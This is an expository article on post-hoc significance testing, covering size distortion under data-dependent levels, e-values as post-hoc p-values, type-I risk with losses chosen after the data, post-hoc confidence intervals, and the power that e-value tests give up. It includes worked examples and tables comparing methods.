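The *size* of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2025) measures how far the size exceeds the nominal level by the *size distortion*, which is the size divided by the level. A test with size 0.02 at level 0.01 has a distortion of 2, while a test with size 0.11 at level 0.10 has a distortion of only 1.1, although both exceed their level by one percentage point.

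When the level depends on the data, the size at level a is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis given that the researcher chose a. Take a researcher who claims the 1% level if p ≤ 0.01 and otherwise tests at the 5% level, and suppose that p is uniform under the null hypothesis. She only ever chooses 0.01 after seeing a p-value that passes, so at that level she always rejects. The size is 1 and the distortion is 100. When she tests at 0.05, she already knows that p is above 0.01, and it falls below 0.05 with probability 4/99, so the distortion is about 0.81. The first case occurs 1% of the time and the second 99% of the time, which gives an average of

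0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.81 = 1.8.

For a fixed level, the average is at most 1. Her freedom to switch between two levels has nearly doubled it.

A simpler formula gives the same average. Write α̃ for the chosen level. The expected size distortion equals

𝔼[1{P ≤ α̃} / α̃],

where the indicator 1{P ≤ α̃} is 1 if the test rejects and 0 if it does not. A false rejection at level a therefore counts 1/a, and anything else counts 0. The example becomes 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1 + 0.8. For the thresholds 0.005 and 0.05, Hemerik and Koning obtain 0.005 × 200 + 0.045 × 20 = 1.9. In general, two levels a₁ < a₂ give 2 − a₁/a₂, which is always below 2.

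Longer menus do more harm. Many papers mark their results with stars at several thresholds, and a researcher who always claims the strictest one that p passes has the following expected distortion for the levels 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05:

| p-value | Probability under the null | Level claimed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.8 |
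| 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| above 0.05 | 0.95 | none | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **3.1** |

Each extra level adds less than 1 to the total, so a menu of k levels has a total of at most k. If the researcher fixes the menu in advance, she can also correct for the choice of level. Multiplying every p-value by 3.1 before comparing it with these four levels brings the total back to 1. This correction reduces power by an amount that the next section measures.

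No multiplier works if the researcher may "reject at level p". Every p-value then leads to a rejection weighted by 1/p, and the average of 1/P is infinite for a uniform P, as the previous section showed. Hemerik and Koning let the researcher claim level p only when p is below some cap, such as 0.05, but the expected distortion is still infinite because the smallest p-values alone make it infinite.

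Hemerik and Koning suggest that researchers could register α before the experiment, but doubt that all researchers have an incentive to do so. The alternative is to use a p-value that remains valid when researchers choose α after seeing the data.

### Post-hoc p-values are reciprocals of e-values

Koning calls a p-value *post-hoc* valid if its expected size distortion is at most 1 for every possible way of choosing the level from the data. There are infinitely many ways to choose, but his theorem reduces the requirement to one average. A p-value P is post-hoc valid if and only if

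𝔼[1/P] ≤ 1

under the null hypothesis.

To prove this, fix the data and so the p-value p. If the chosen level α is below p, the test does not reject and the distortion is 0. If α is at least p, the test rejects and the distortion is 1/α, which is largest when α = p. The distortion is therefore at most 1/p however the level is chosen, and rejecting at level p always attains this bound. The largest expected distortion is thus 𝔼[1/P]. If this is at most 1, every way of choosing the level is safe, and if it is above 1, rejecting at level p is not.

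This is the condition for 1/P to be an e-value, so the post-hoc p-values are exactly the reciprocals of e-values. Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas showed in 2022, for many hypotheses, that e-values remain valid when thresholds are chosen after seeing the data. Koning showed the converse for a single hypothesis. If a set of tests, one per level, remains valid when the level is chosen after seeing the data, it is equivalent to rejecting when some e-value is at least 1/α.

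Markov's inequality is usually loose at a fixed level, so an e-value test errs less often than the level permits (0.6% of the time rather than 5% in the coin example). The proof also shows that this slack covers the other levels the researcher might have chosen. If she always claims the strictest level that the e-value allows, the expected distortion is exactly 𝔼[E]. Koning calls this identity "Markov's equality" and says that it was the original inspiration for the work.

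For the coin, rejecting at level p with the ordinary p-value has an expected distortion of 8.05, the average of 1/P found in the previous section. With the likelihood ratio for a 70% coin as the e-value, a researcher may claim the 5% level at 16 or 17 heads and the 1% level at 18 or more, and her expected distortion is about 0.13. If she instead claims the strictest level the e-value allows whenever that level is below 1, her expected distortion is 0.77. The e-value's expected value under the null is 1, and the remaining 0.23 comes from e-values below 1, which correspond to levels above 1.

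A useful post-hoc p-value must be able to exceed 1. If P never exceeded 1, then 1/P would never be below 1, and its average could stay at or below 1 only if P always equalled 1. Ten heads in 20 tosses give e = 0.175 and a post-hoc p-value of 5.7. Koning explains that this value is a level, not a probability. A test's size cannot exceed 1, but the level assigned to it can. Reporting 1 instead of 5.7 changes no decision at any level below 1, but it hides how much the bet lost.

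### Losses chosen after the data

Researchers usually lower α because a stricter level would justify a bolder action, such as a larger investment or a wider vaccination campaign. Grünwald therefore replaces levels with losses. A false rejection causes a loss L, and a test is *type-I risk safe* if its expected loss under the null hypothesis is at most 1. If L is fixed at 1/α, this is the ordinary requirement that the type-I error rate be at most α. For example, a loss of 20 that occurs at most 5% of the time averages at most 1.

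The two theories differ when the action depends on the strength of the evidence. Grünwald imagines a vaccine trial that tests the null hypothesis of at most 30% efficacy, with a plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the trial rejects it. The p-value is tiny and the virus spreads faster than expected, so the authorities consider vaccinating everyone over 40, which carries a larger loss if the vaccine does not work. In another example, two old studies of a medicine each rejected "no effect" at α = 0.05, with p below 0.01. A company that can now make the medicine cheaply would do so if the studies had used α = 0.01. In both examples, the researchers had not set a significance level or a loss for the new decision.

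Even losses set in advance cause trouble when there are more than two actions. Suppose a mild action costs 20 if the null hypothesis is true, a drastic one 100 and an extreme one 500. The natural rule with a p-value is to take the boldest action for which p times the loss is at most 1. This selects the mild action for p between 0.01 and 0.05, the drastic one between 0.002 and 0.01 and the extreme one below 0.002. Its expected loss is

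0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

which is the expected size distortion of the menu 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05. As the number of possible actions grows, the expected loss can become infinite.

With an e-value, the rule is to take the boldest action whose loss is at most e. Because the loss never exceeds e, however the list of actions was chosen, its average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. In the coin example, the rule allows the mild action after 16 or 17 heads and the drastic one after 18, where e = 154. An all-or-nothing e-value with α = 0.05 would also keep the average loss at or below 1, but it would never allow more than the mild action, however extreme the data.

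Grünwald shows that every type-I risk safe rule keeps its loss below some e-value. The proof takes the largest loss the rule could incur on each data set, over all the decisions it might be used for, and shows that this maximum is an e-value. The only safe way he knows to use a p-value for such decisions is to convert it into an e-value first.

### Which safe tests are worth using

Safety is a weak requirement, since a test that never rejects is safe. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues ask which safe tests cannot be improved. Their example is a funder who can invest b units of 100,000 in producing a drug. An early trial tested the drug at α = 0.05 and found p below 0.001. The funder wants to invest more because the result is strong, but the company can guarantee only a 5% false positive rate.

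If the drug does not work, the funder loses the b units invested. If the funder invests only when b is at most e, the average loss on an ineffective drug is at most one unit, even if the company asks for more money because the trial went well. Shafer's calibrator turns p = 0.001 into e = 30.6, so the funder could invest up to 30 units. A funder who used 1/p as the limit instead would invest up to 1,000 units, and the average loss over many ineffective drugs would have no bound.

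Missing a drug that works also incurs a loss, called the *type-II loss*. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues call a safe test *admissible* if no other safe test has an expected type-II loss that is never higher and sometimes lower. This comparison depends on how the stake b may vary with the data. They solve the two extreme cases for a simple null hypothesis against a simple alternative.

If the stakes may depend on the data in any way, almost every e-value that averages exactly 1 under the null hypothesis gives an admissible test, provided that missing a real effect matters less and less, relative to a false rejection, as the stakes grow. Even the likelihood ratio for an absurd alternative qualifies. Its test would do well if the stakes happened to be large only on the data sets where that ratio is large, and no other test beats it for every way the stakes could depend on the data. Chugg, Lardy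 and colleagues call the result "disappointingly liberal".

The other way to compare tests is to treat the stake as independent of the data, while still requiring safety when it isn't. This suits a funder whose drug, if it works, returns the same amount whatever the investment. For continuous data and tests that do not randomize, a test is admissible exactly when its e-value averages 1, takes only the value 0 or values that match a possible loss, and never falls as the likelihood ratio rises. With a single loss of 1/α, the only such e-value equals 1/α when the likelihood ratio is in the top α fraction of its distribution under the null hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. This is Neyman and Pearson's most powerful level-α test.

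When many losses are possible, more than one e-value can meet the conditions. If every positive loss is possible, the likelihood ratio and the all-or-nothing e-value are both admissible. A test can therefore have the highest possible power at one level, but Chugg, Lardy and colleagues prove that it then cannot reject at any stricter level unless it randomizes. With randomization, a test with the highest possible power at the 5% level may reject at the 1% level with probability 0.2 whenever it would reject at the 5% level, because a loss of 100 with probability 0.2 has the same expected value as a loss of 20.

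The theory does not yet cover the most realistic version of the drug example, in which the return grows with the investment and the company proposes larger sums after better results. This case lies between the two that have been solved. The main classification also remains open for composite hypotheses.

### What the average does not bound

Post-hoc validity limits an average over all the levels a researcher might have claimed, not the error rate given the level she did claim. Suppose a field runs 10,000 studies of true null hypotheses and uses post-hoc p-values. A false rejection counts 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level, and the expected total is at most 10,000. The field could reach this limit with 500 false rejections at the 5% level, with 100 at the 1% level, or with 250 at the 5% level and 50 at the 1% level. If researchers choose the 1% level only when they can reject at it,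 every one of these studies tested at that level ends in a false rejection. The error rate among them is 100 times the claimed 1%, just as with ordinary p-values. The e-value keeps the average within the limit by making such cases rarer.

Koning proves that if the error rate given each chosen level a must be at most a, however the level is chosen, then the test can never reject at any level below 1. The reason is that the researcher could set α equal to the p-value p. She would then always reject, so the error rate given the level p would be 1, which exceeds p whenever p is below 1.

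The conditional demand also rules out harmless behaviour. Suppose a researcher tests at the 1% level but reports a rejection at the 2% level when p ≤ 0.01. Her claims are weaker than a fixed 1% test would allow, but she always rejects when she chooses 0.02, so the conditional distortion is 1/0.02 = 50. The expected distortion is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which reflects her caution. The conditional measure is also erratic. A choice between 0.0499 and 0.05 gives a worst-case conditional distortion of about 20, while the expected distortion is 1.002, barely above the value of 1 for a fixed level.

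### Risk or error probability

Chugg, Lardy and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about replacing error probabilities with expected losses, and the unease has some basis. Ordinary p-values keep one guarantee even when α is chosen after seeing the data. However the epidemiologist picks her level, she can falsely claim the 1% level or a stricter one at most 1% of the time, since any such claim requires p ≤ 0.01. A reader who only wants to know how often true null hypotheses produce claims that strong doesn't need an e-value. The expected distortion also weights false rejections by how strict the level is, so that one at the 1% level counts as five times as bad as one at the 5% level.

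Counting a false rejection as a loss of 1/α is literal for the funder, who stakes that amount, but a convention for a journal. Koning acknowledges that measuring distortion by a ratio is a choice and also considers the difference, size minus level. Under that measure, a p-value remains valid when the level is chosen after seeing the data if its average under the null hypothesis is at least 1. This condition does not guarantee ordinary validity. A p-value that equals 0.001 half the time and 2 otherwise satisfies it, yet rejects a true null hypothesis at the 0.1% level half the time. Koning shows that, within a broad family of averages that includes the geometric and harmonic means, 𝔼[1/P] ≤ 1 is the weakest condition that still guarantees ordinary validity.

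Chugg, Lardy and colleagues offer four arguments for accepting risk:

- Statistical decision theory has used expected loss since Abraham Wald recast testing in those terms in 1939, and a large body of theory supports it.
- Researchers who want to keep significance levels, power and reject-or-not decisions, but also want to choose the level late, currently have no other framework. Bayesian decisions also allow late-chosen losses, but without an error guarantee that is free of a prior.
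- People misunderstand p-values so persistently that a different measure might leave some of the confusion behind.
- An error probability tempts people to treat one study as settled once p falls below α, while a bound on average loss reminds them that any single study may be wrong.

The second argument is the strongest, because the theorems show that anyone who wants this kind of guarantee has to use an e-value, explicitly or implicitly. The first shows that expected loss is a reasonable measure, but not that 1/α is the right loss for a given problem. The last two are predictions about how people will behave, and the paper offers no evidence for them. A mean of a ratio may prove as easy to misread as a p-value. All sides can agree that if a researcher keeps to her planned level, the expected loss is the ordinary type I error rate divided by α, so a post-hoc p-value gives her the usual guarantee.

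### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value at least 95% of the time. An analyst can also choose its level after seeing the data. For example, someone estimating how much a vaccine changes the rate of a disease may compute a 99% interval, find it too wide to guide any decision, and try 95% and then 90%. The interval she finally reports does not have its stated coverage. Alpha-spending, an accepted remedy, divides α among the analyses, but each analysis then has less power, and the analyst has to plan them all in advance.

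Post-hoc intervals use one e-value for each candidate value θ of the unknown quantity, testing the null hypothesis that θ is the true value. The interval at level α contains every θ whose e-value is below 1/α, so it misses the true value only when that value's e-value is at least 1/α. If a miss counts as 1/α and a hit as 0, the result never exceeds the e-value of the true value. That e-value averages at most 1, so the average weighted miss is also at most 1, however the analyst picks α. Over repeated studies, only this weighted average is guaranteed. If the analyst chooses the level from the data each time, her 95% intervals may contain the truth less than 95% of the time.

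Intervals that allow the level to be chosen after seeing the data are wider than ordinary ones. For the mean of normal data with known variance, Grünwald's interval extends 2.72 standard errors on either side of the estimate at α = 0.05, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval. This makes it about 1.4 times as wide, and the ratio is larger if the sample size or the level differs from what the analyst expected when choosing the e-value.

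Most intervals in applied work rely on large-sample approximations, because the exact distribution of the data is unknown. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case. It divides the sum of the data's deviations from θ by the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. In large samples, this ratio approximately follows the standard normal distribution of X in the first section, so substituting it for X in exp(λX − λ²/2) gives an approximate e-value. The method requires only that the data have a finite variance, but the bound on the average holds only in the limit as the sample grows.

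The analyst has to fix λ before knowing α, because the guarantee would not hold if the e-value changed with the level. The best λ for a known level is √(2 ln(2/α)), so Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues suggest guessing the level in advance and using its λ. If the guess and the level finally chosen both lie between 0.001 and 0.2, the interval is at most about 18% wider in large samples than with the ideal λ.

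They also simulated an analyst who abuses the freedom to choose α after seeing the data. In each of 1,000 trials, the analyst took 1,000 normal observations with mean 0 and searched for the smallest α at which the interval excluded 0. The average of 1/α, counting only levels up to 1, was 7.1 for the ordinary interval and 0.53 for the interval with a guessed level. The figure of 7.1 understates the problem. The search stopped at α = 0.00001, for which the exact average would be about 12.5. About a quarter of that comes from p-values below 0.0001, which 1,000 trials usually do not contain. With no lower limit on α, the average would be infinite.

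## How much power is lost

At any level fixed in advance, an e-value test needs stronger data to reject than an ordinary test. Koning gives an example with a single normal observation of variance 1, whose mean is 0 under the null hypothesis and 1 under the alternative. The best ordinary test at the 5% level rejects when the likelihood ratio is at least about 3.14, which means an observation of at least 1.645. The e-value test requires the same likelihood ratio to be at least 20, which means an observation of at least 3.50. If the mean is 1, the ordinary test rejects 26% of the time and the e-value test 0.6% of the time.

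Few researchers would run a study with 26% power. In a study designed for the usual 80% power, the loss is less extreme but still large.

### A study with 80% power

In the one-sided test of a normal mean, the standardised sum X has variance 1 and averages 0 under the null hypothesis. The ordinary test rejects when X is at least 1.645. To reject 80% of the time, the researcher needs enough data for X to average 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49. If the true effect is half a standard deviation per measurement, 25 measurements are enough.

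The likelihood-ratio e-value for this alternative is exp(λX − λ²/2) with λ = 2.49. It reaches 20 when

X ≥ (ln 20)/λ + λ/2 = 1.20 + 1.24 = 2.45,

which is almost exactly the average of X under the alternative, so the power is only a little over one half. A researcher who has just the p-value and converts it with a generic calibrator does worse:

| Test at the 5% level | Largest p that rejects | Smallest X that rejects | Power | Sample needed for 80% power |
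|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 0.05 | 1.645 | 80% | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio, e ≥ 20 | 0.0072 | 2.448 | 52% | 1.75 to 1.90 |
| Shafer's calibrator, p^(−1/2) − 1 ≥ 20 | 0.0023 | 2.838 | 36% | 2.19 |
| κ = 1/2 calibrator, 1/(2√p) ≥ 20 | 0.0006 | 3.227 | 23% | 2.68 |

The last column is relative to the ordinary test. The average of X grows with the square root of the sample size, so raising it from 2.49 to 3.29 takes (3.29/2.49)² = 1.75 times as much data. For the effect of half a standard deviation, the four tests need about 25, 44 to 48, 55 and 67 measurements.

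The likelihood ratio has a range because the researcher must choose λ. Setting λ to √(2 ln 20) = 2.45 lets the e-value reach 20 at the smallest possible X, whatever the true mean, and requires 1.75 times the data. Raising λ to match the larger mean of the bigger study requires 1.90 times the data. The ordinary test requires no such choice, and a wrong guess reduces the power. In the original study, setting λ to half the true mean of X cuts the power from 52% to 29%, and setting it to twice the true mean cuts the power to 27%.

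The loss also depends on the size of the effect. When the ordinary test has 50%, 80% and 99% power, the likelihood-ratio e-value with the right λ has 16%, 52% and 89%, respectively. Trials with planned interim looks show a similar pattern. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) reports power gaps of 2.1 to 28.5 percentage points, with the smallest at a large effect.

The relative increase in sample size is smaller at stricter significance levels. For 80% power, the likelihood-ratio e-value with the best λ needs 1.50 times the sample of the ordinary test at the 1% level and 1.34 times at the 0.1% level.

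Converting a p-value to an e-value does not in itself lose power here, because the normal likelihood ratio is a calibrator. Even generic calibrators can have more power than e-values computed from the data, if those e-values are generic too. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) simulated studies in which researchers run many defensible analyses of one data set, and found that simple calibrators had more power than two general-purpose e-values, the universal and the soft-rank. The universal e-value fits the alternative on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The soft-rank e-value compares a statistic with its average over reshuffled or simulated data.

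### Where the power goes

An e-value's expected value under the null hypothesis must not exceed 1. The all-or-nothing e-value for α = 0.05 equals 20 when the ordinary test rejects and 0 otherwise, so its expected value under the null is exactly 1 (20 × 0.05). Rejecting when it equals 20 gives the same decisions as the ordinary test, so it loses no power at the 5% level.

An e-value that equals 20 when a 5% test rejects and 0 otherwise can never support a claim at the 1% level, which requires an e-value of 100. Its expected value under the null hypothesis is already 1, the maximum allowed, so raising it for some results means lowering it for others. Suppose the researcher raises it from 20 to 100 for the most extreme results, which have probability q under the null hypothesis. This adds 80q to the expected value, so she has to stop rejecting for other results with a total null probability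 of 4q. Allowing claims at a stricter level therefore reduces power at the 5% level.

The likelihood ratio spreads its expected value under the null much more widely. Because the null density cancels, each set of outcomes contributes an amount equal to its probability under the alternative. In the worked example, 48% of the total comes from e-values below 20, which are too small to reject the null at the 5% level, and another 6% comes from e-values above 1,000.

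An e-value below 20, such as 8, can still be useful because it can be multiplied by the e-value of a later study. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) argues that such ways of combining results often justify the loss of power. But a researcher who will make only one decision gains nothing from the part of the budget used on e-values below 20.

### Paying for several levels

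A researcher may want to choose among a few levels, which is less restrictive than one fixed level but short of complete freedom. In Hemerik and Koning's example, she wants to claim either 0.005 or 0.05, depending on the result, and an ordinary p-value gives her an expected size distortion of 1.9. She can reduce it to 1 by letting each level contribute half. A claim at 0.005 counts 200, so she makes it only when p ≤ 0.0025, which contributes 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5. A claim at 0.05 counts 20, so she can make it over a further range of 0.025, up to p = 0.0275. The result is an e-value that equals 200, 20 or 0.

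In the worked example, a test fixed in advance at 0.05 has 80% power, and one fixed at 0.005 has 46%. With the menu, the researcher reaches 0.05 in 71% of studies and 0.005 in 37%. *Bentkus-type asymptotic e-values* (Martinez-Taboada, Chugg and Ramdas, 2026) mentions a simpler rule that divides every level by the number of levels on the menu. Here it would reject at level 0.005 when p ≤ 0.0025 and at level 0.05 when p ≤ 0.025, which leaves 5% of the budget unused and lowers the 71% to 70%.

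The researcher loses more power when she allows herself more levels to choose from. For the four levels of the previous section (0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001), she multiplies p by 3.1 before comparing it with any of them. To allow every level between 0.05 and 0.001, she multiplies p by 4.9, because claiming the strictest level in that range that an ordinary p-value passes has an expected distortion of 1 + ln 50 = 4.9. For the worked example, the table gives the probability that each method supports a claim at a given level or a stricter one.

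| Method | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, level fixed in advance | 80% | 56% | 46% | 27% |
| All-or-nothing e-value, α = 5% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Menu of 5% and 0.5% | 71% | 37% | 37% | 0% |
| Menu of four levels | 64% | 41% | 32% | 18% |
| Every level from 5% to 0.1% | 57% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| Likelihood-ratio e-value | 52% | 27% | 19% | 6% |
| Shafer's calibrator | 36% | 11% | 6% | 1% |

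The first row describes four different tests, and a researcher may use only one of them. Each later row describes a single e-value, for which the researcher may pick the significance level after seeing the data.

The fifth row shows that a researcher can keep the freedom to choose a level and lose less power than she would with the likelihood ratio. If she might claim any level from 5% to 0.1%, she has 57% power at 5%, and more power than with the likelihood ratio at all four levels in the table. She gains this by giving up power at levels outside that range. At the 10% level, she still has 57% power, while the likelihood ratio has 62%. If her result is not significant at 5%, her e-value is 0, so multiplying it by other e-values later would also give 0, however strong their evidence.

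### What replaces power

Different e-values do best at different levels, so it would help to have one measure of power for a level chosen after seeing the data. Ordinary power does not work here. A researcher who makes the strongest claim available rejects at the level of her post-hoc p-value, and Koning points out that she then always rejects, whether or not the effect is real. Since she cannot increase her probability of rejection, she can only try to make the e-value large under the alternative. The e-value varies from study to study, so she also has to decide what "large" means.

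The average e-value under the alternative is a poor measure of how well an e-value performs. In the normal example with X averaging θ, the e-value exp(λX − λ²/2) averages exp(λθ), which grows without limit as λ increases. For large λ, the average is huge only because a tiny fraction of studies give enormous e-values, while nearly all the others give e-values close to zero.

Most of the literature averages the logarithm instead. The *e-power* of an e-value E against an alternative is

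𝔼₁[ln E],

where the subscript means that the alternative is true. The logarithm suits repeated bets. A sceptic who puts the entire stake into one independent study after another ends up with the product of the e-values. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so after k similar studies the stake is roughly exp(k × e-power). The e-value with the highest e-power makes the stake grow fastest and is called *log-optimal* or *growth-rate optimal*.

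For a simple null hypothesis and a simple alternative, the e-value with the greatest e-power is the likelihood ratio L = f₁/f₀, where f₀ and f₁ are the densities of the data under the null and the alternative. Its e-power is 𝔼₁[ln(f₁/f₀)], the Kullback–Leibler divergence from f₀ to f₁. The argument that identified the best calibrator also applies here. Every e-value that averages exactly 1 under the null is the likelihood ratio of some distribution to the null, and its e-power is lower than L's by the divergence from that distribution to f₁. Dombowsky, Engelhardt and Ramdas (2026) note in *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* that a log-optimal e-value, called the *numeraire*, also exists for every composite null hypothesis.

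In the normal example, the e-power is

λθ − λ²/2 = θ²/2 − (λ − θ)²/2,

which is largest at λ = θ. A sceptic who sets λ to half the true mean keeps three quarters of the maximum, and one who doubles it has an e-power of 0. E-power therefore penalises overconfidence more than timidity, while the power at e ≥ 20 fell by nearly the same amount in both cases. With θ = 2.49, the maximum is 3.09, and the typical e-value is exp(3.09), or about 22. The κ = 1/2 calibrator has an e-power of about 2.05, for a typical e-value of about 8.

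E-power and ordinary power can rank the same e-values in opposite orders. The all-or-nothing e-value has the highest possible power at its level, but its e-power is minus infinity because it equals 0 in the 20% of studies that do not reject. A sceptic who reinvests everything in such bets loses it all at the first study that does not reject. The menus in the table have the same problem. In Koning's small example, where the mean is 1, the e-value with the log-optimal λ = 1 reaches 20 only 0.6% of the time. Using λ = 2.45 raises this to 7.4%, but the e-power is then −0.55.

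### Utility functions

*How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (Koning, 2024) treats ordinary power and e-power as special cases of expected utility. The researcher chooses a utility function U, which gives the value she places on an e-value of each size, and looks for the e-value that maximizes expected utility under the alternative, 𝔼₁[U(E)].

For a simple null hypothesis the solution takes one step. Put a price c on each unit of the budget and, separately for each possible data set, choose the number z that maximises

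L·U(z) − c·z.

If some penalty rate makes the resulting e-value average exactly 1 under the null hypothesis, no other e-value has a higher average utility. The resulting e-value maximizes utility minus penalty for each data set, and therefore on average. Every other e-value averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so its average penalty is no larger and its average utility can't be higher. Koning proves this for any utility function and proves an analogous result for composite null hypotheses.

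Ordinary testing corresponds to U(z) = min(z, 1/α), which Koning calls the *Neyman–Pearson utility*. Evidence beyond 1/α adds no utility. When L is above c, increasing z is a net gain until z reaches 1/α, so the best choice is z = 1/α. When L is below c, any increase is a net loss, so the best choice is z = 0. The result is the all-or-nothing e-value of the most powerful test.

With U(z) = ln z, the best z is L/c. If the same outcomes are possible under f₀ and f₁, the budget constraint gives c = 1, so the best z is the likelihood ratio L. Under this utility, a rejection at the 1% level is worth twice as much as one at the 10% level.

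Koning links the Neyman–Pearson and logarithmic utilities through the power utilities (zʰ − 1)/h, which can also be capped at 1/α. Setting h = 1 with a cap gives the Neyman–Pearson utility, and letting h go to 0 without a cap gives the logarithm. For h below 1 and no cap, the best e-value is proportional to L raised to the power 1/(1 − h). In the normal example, this changes the bet from λ = θ to λ = θ/(1 − h), which is twice the true mean when h = 1/2 and half of it when h = −1. In the small example, λ = 2.45 is optimal for h of about 0.59.

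A *step utility* suits a researcher who cares about a few conventional levels and adds a fixed reward for reaching each one. Suppose she values reaching 5%, and then going on to reach 0.5%, equally. The likelihood ratio required for each step is then proportional to the increase in the e-value. The e-value increases by 20 in the first step (from 0 to 20) and by 180 in the second (from 20 to 200), so the second step requires a likelihood ratio nine times as large. The half-and-half menu in the worked example requires likelihood ratios of 5.4 and 48.8, which differ by a factor of 9.1, so it is almost exactly the best e-value for her. A researcher who cared more about the 0.5% level would allocate more than half the budget to it.

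Koning objects to using e-power to judge e-values in every setting. He accepts logarithmic utility for long series of similar studies. When a decision needs evidence of 1/α from a single batch of data, he considers the Neyman–Pearson utility appropriate, and the researcher should then run an ordinary test rather than compute a likelihood ratio and compare it with 20. But he doubts that many practitioners have that utility, because it assigns a rejection at the 1% level no more value than one at the 5% level.

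For nearly all sensible utility functions, the best e-value never falls as the likelihood ratio rises, as *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) also notes. With a simple null hypothesis, a reader who has the likelihood ratio can therefore work out the best e-value for any utility function. With a composite null hypothesis, however, the likelihood ratio has to be taken against a particular distribution, which changes with the utility function and may lie outside the null hypothesis. Koning concludes that an author would have to report a collection of likelihood ratios to serve every reader.

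### Ways to recover power

Some methods lower the threshold of 20 or change the e-value so that it reaches 20 sooner. In the worked example they recover about half of the lost power at the 5% level, but some of them no longer let the analyst choose the level after seeing the data.

| Method | Power at 5% | Level may depend on the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, e ≥ 20 | 52% | Yes |
| Likelihood ratio, randomised threshold | 66% | Yes, if chosen before the random draw |
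| Likelihood ratio, e ≥ 10 | 62% | No |
| Likelihood ratio, e ≥ 7.4 | 67% | No |
| Bentkus-type e-value, tuned to 5% | 66% | Yes |

Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities*, replace the threshold 1/α with U/α. This is the same as rejecting when the randomised p-value U/E from the section on conversion is at most α, which happens with probability min(αE, 1) given the data. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) stresses that drawing U changes only the final decision, not the e-value.

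In the worked example, X = 2 gives e = 6.6. The ordinary e-value test does not reject at this value, while the randomised test rejects about a third of the time. Randomising raises the power from 52% to 66% and the actual type I error from 0.7% to 3.1%. The error stays below 5% because the part of an e-value above 20 does not increase the probability of rejection.

Koning shows that the post-hoc guarantee holds if the researcher chooses the level α before she draws U. Given the data, the chance of rejection divided by α is then min(αE, 1)/α, which never exceeds E, however she chose α. If she draws U first, she can claim the level U/E and always reject. Her expected distortion is then the average of E/U, which is infinite because 1/U has an infinite average.

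Ramdas and Manole also offer a milder kind of randomisation for a researcher with two e-values for the same hypothesis. She picks one by a coin toss and rejects if either that e-value or the average of the two is at least 1/α. This rule rejects at least as often as using the average alone. The level may again depend on the data but not on the coin toss, because for any threshold t above the average, the chance that the toss picks an e-value of at least t is at most the average divided by t.

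Randomised tests have never been popular, because statisticians dislike results that depend on something other than the data. In classical testing they lose little by avoiding randomisation, since the most powerful test needs it only for discrete data. But when the level is chosen after seeing the data, Chugg, Lardy and colleagues find that if randomisation is allowed, every admissible test uses it, even for continuous data. Koning would skip the random draw and report αE, or simply E, as the evidence.

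**Thresholds from the shape of the distribution.** Markov's inequality allows for a worst case that few e-values in practice resemble. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (Blier-Wong and Wang, 2024) derives lower thresholds for a researcher who knows something about the shape of her e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis but not the exact distribution.

If the e-value has a decreasing density, e converts to a p-value of 1/(2e), which halves the threshold to 1/(2α), or 10 at the 5% level. In the worst case for a threshold t, the density is flat from 0 to 2t and all remaining probability is at 0. The flat part has an average of t, so its probability can be at most 1/t if the e-value is to average 1. Half of that probability lies above t, so the chance of exceeding t is at most 1/(2t). The same threshold holds for a density with a single peak when α is small. If the density is decreasing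 only above 1, the threshold at the 5% level is 10.03. If the logarithm of the e-value has a symmetric density with a single peak, the threshold falls to about 1/(2.718α), or 7.4.

The likelihood ratio in the worked example meets the last condition, because its logarithm is normal. These thresholds aren't needed there, since the exact distribution is known and gives the cutoff of the ordinary test. They are meant for e-values whose distribution is too complicated to calculate. Blier-Wong and Wang's example is a universal e-value for testing a standard normal distribution against an equal mixture of two normals with unknown means. They simulated 10,000 of these e-values under the null hypothesis. The histogram is irregular, but it falls steadily above 1, and the histogram of the logarithms falls steadily above 0. This justifies the threshold of about 7.4, provided that the simulated shape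 matches the true one.

The post-hoc guarantee no longer holds when the threshold is lowered. Suppose the researcher in the worked example always claims the strictest level that the halved threshold allows, provided it is 5% or below. Each false rejection then counts as 2E instead of E, and her expected distortion is 1.25. With the threshold of 7.4, it is 1.82.

**Bentkus-type e-values.** Martinez-Taboada and colleagues keep the threshold at 20 and change the e-value. The exponential e-value exp(λX − λ²/2) reaches 1/α at X = √(2 ln(1/α)) at best, which is 2.45 for α = 0.05, while the ordinary test needs only 1.645. They replace the exponential with a function that is 0 up to a chosen point λ and then rises as a power of the distance from it:

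E = max(X − λ, 0)ᵃ / I, where I is the average of max(Z − λ, 0)ᵃ for a standard normal Z.

Dividing by I gives the e-value a mean of 1 when X is standard normal. The idea comes from inequalities that Bentkus developed in the 2000s. When a = 0, the formula gives the all-or-nothing e-value, and as a grows, it becomes more like the exponential.

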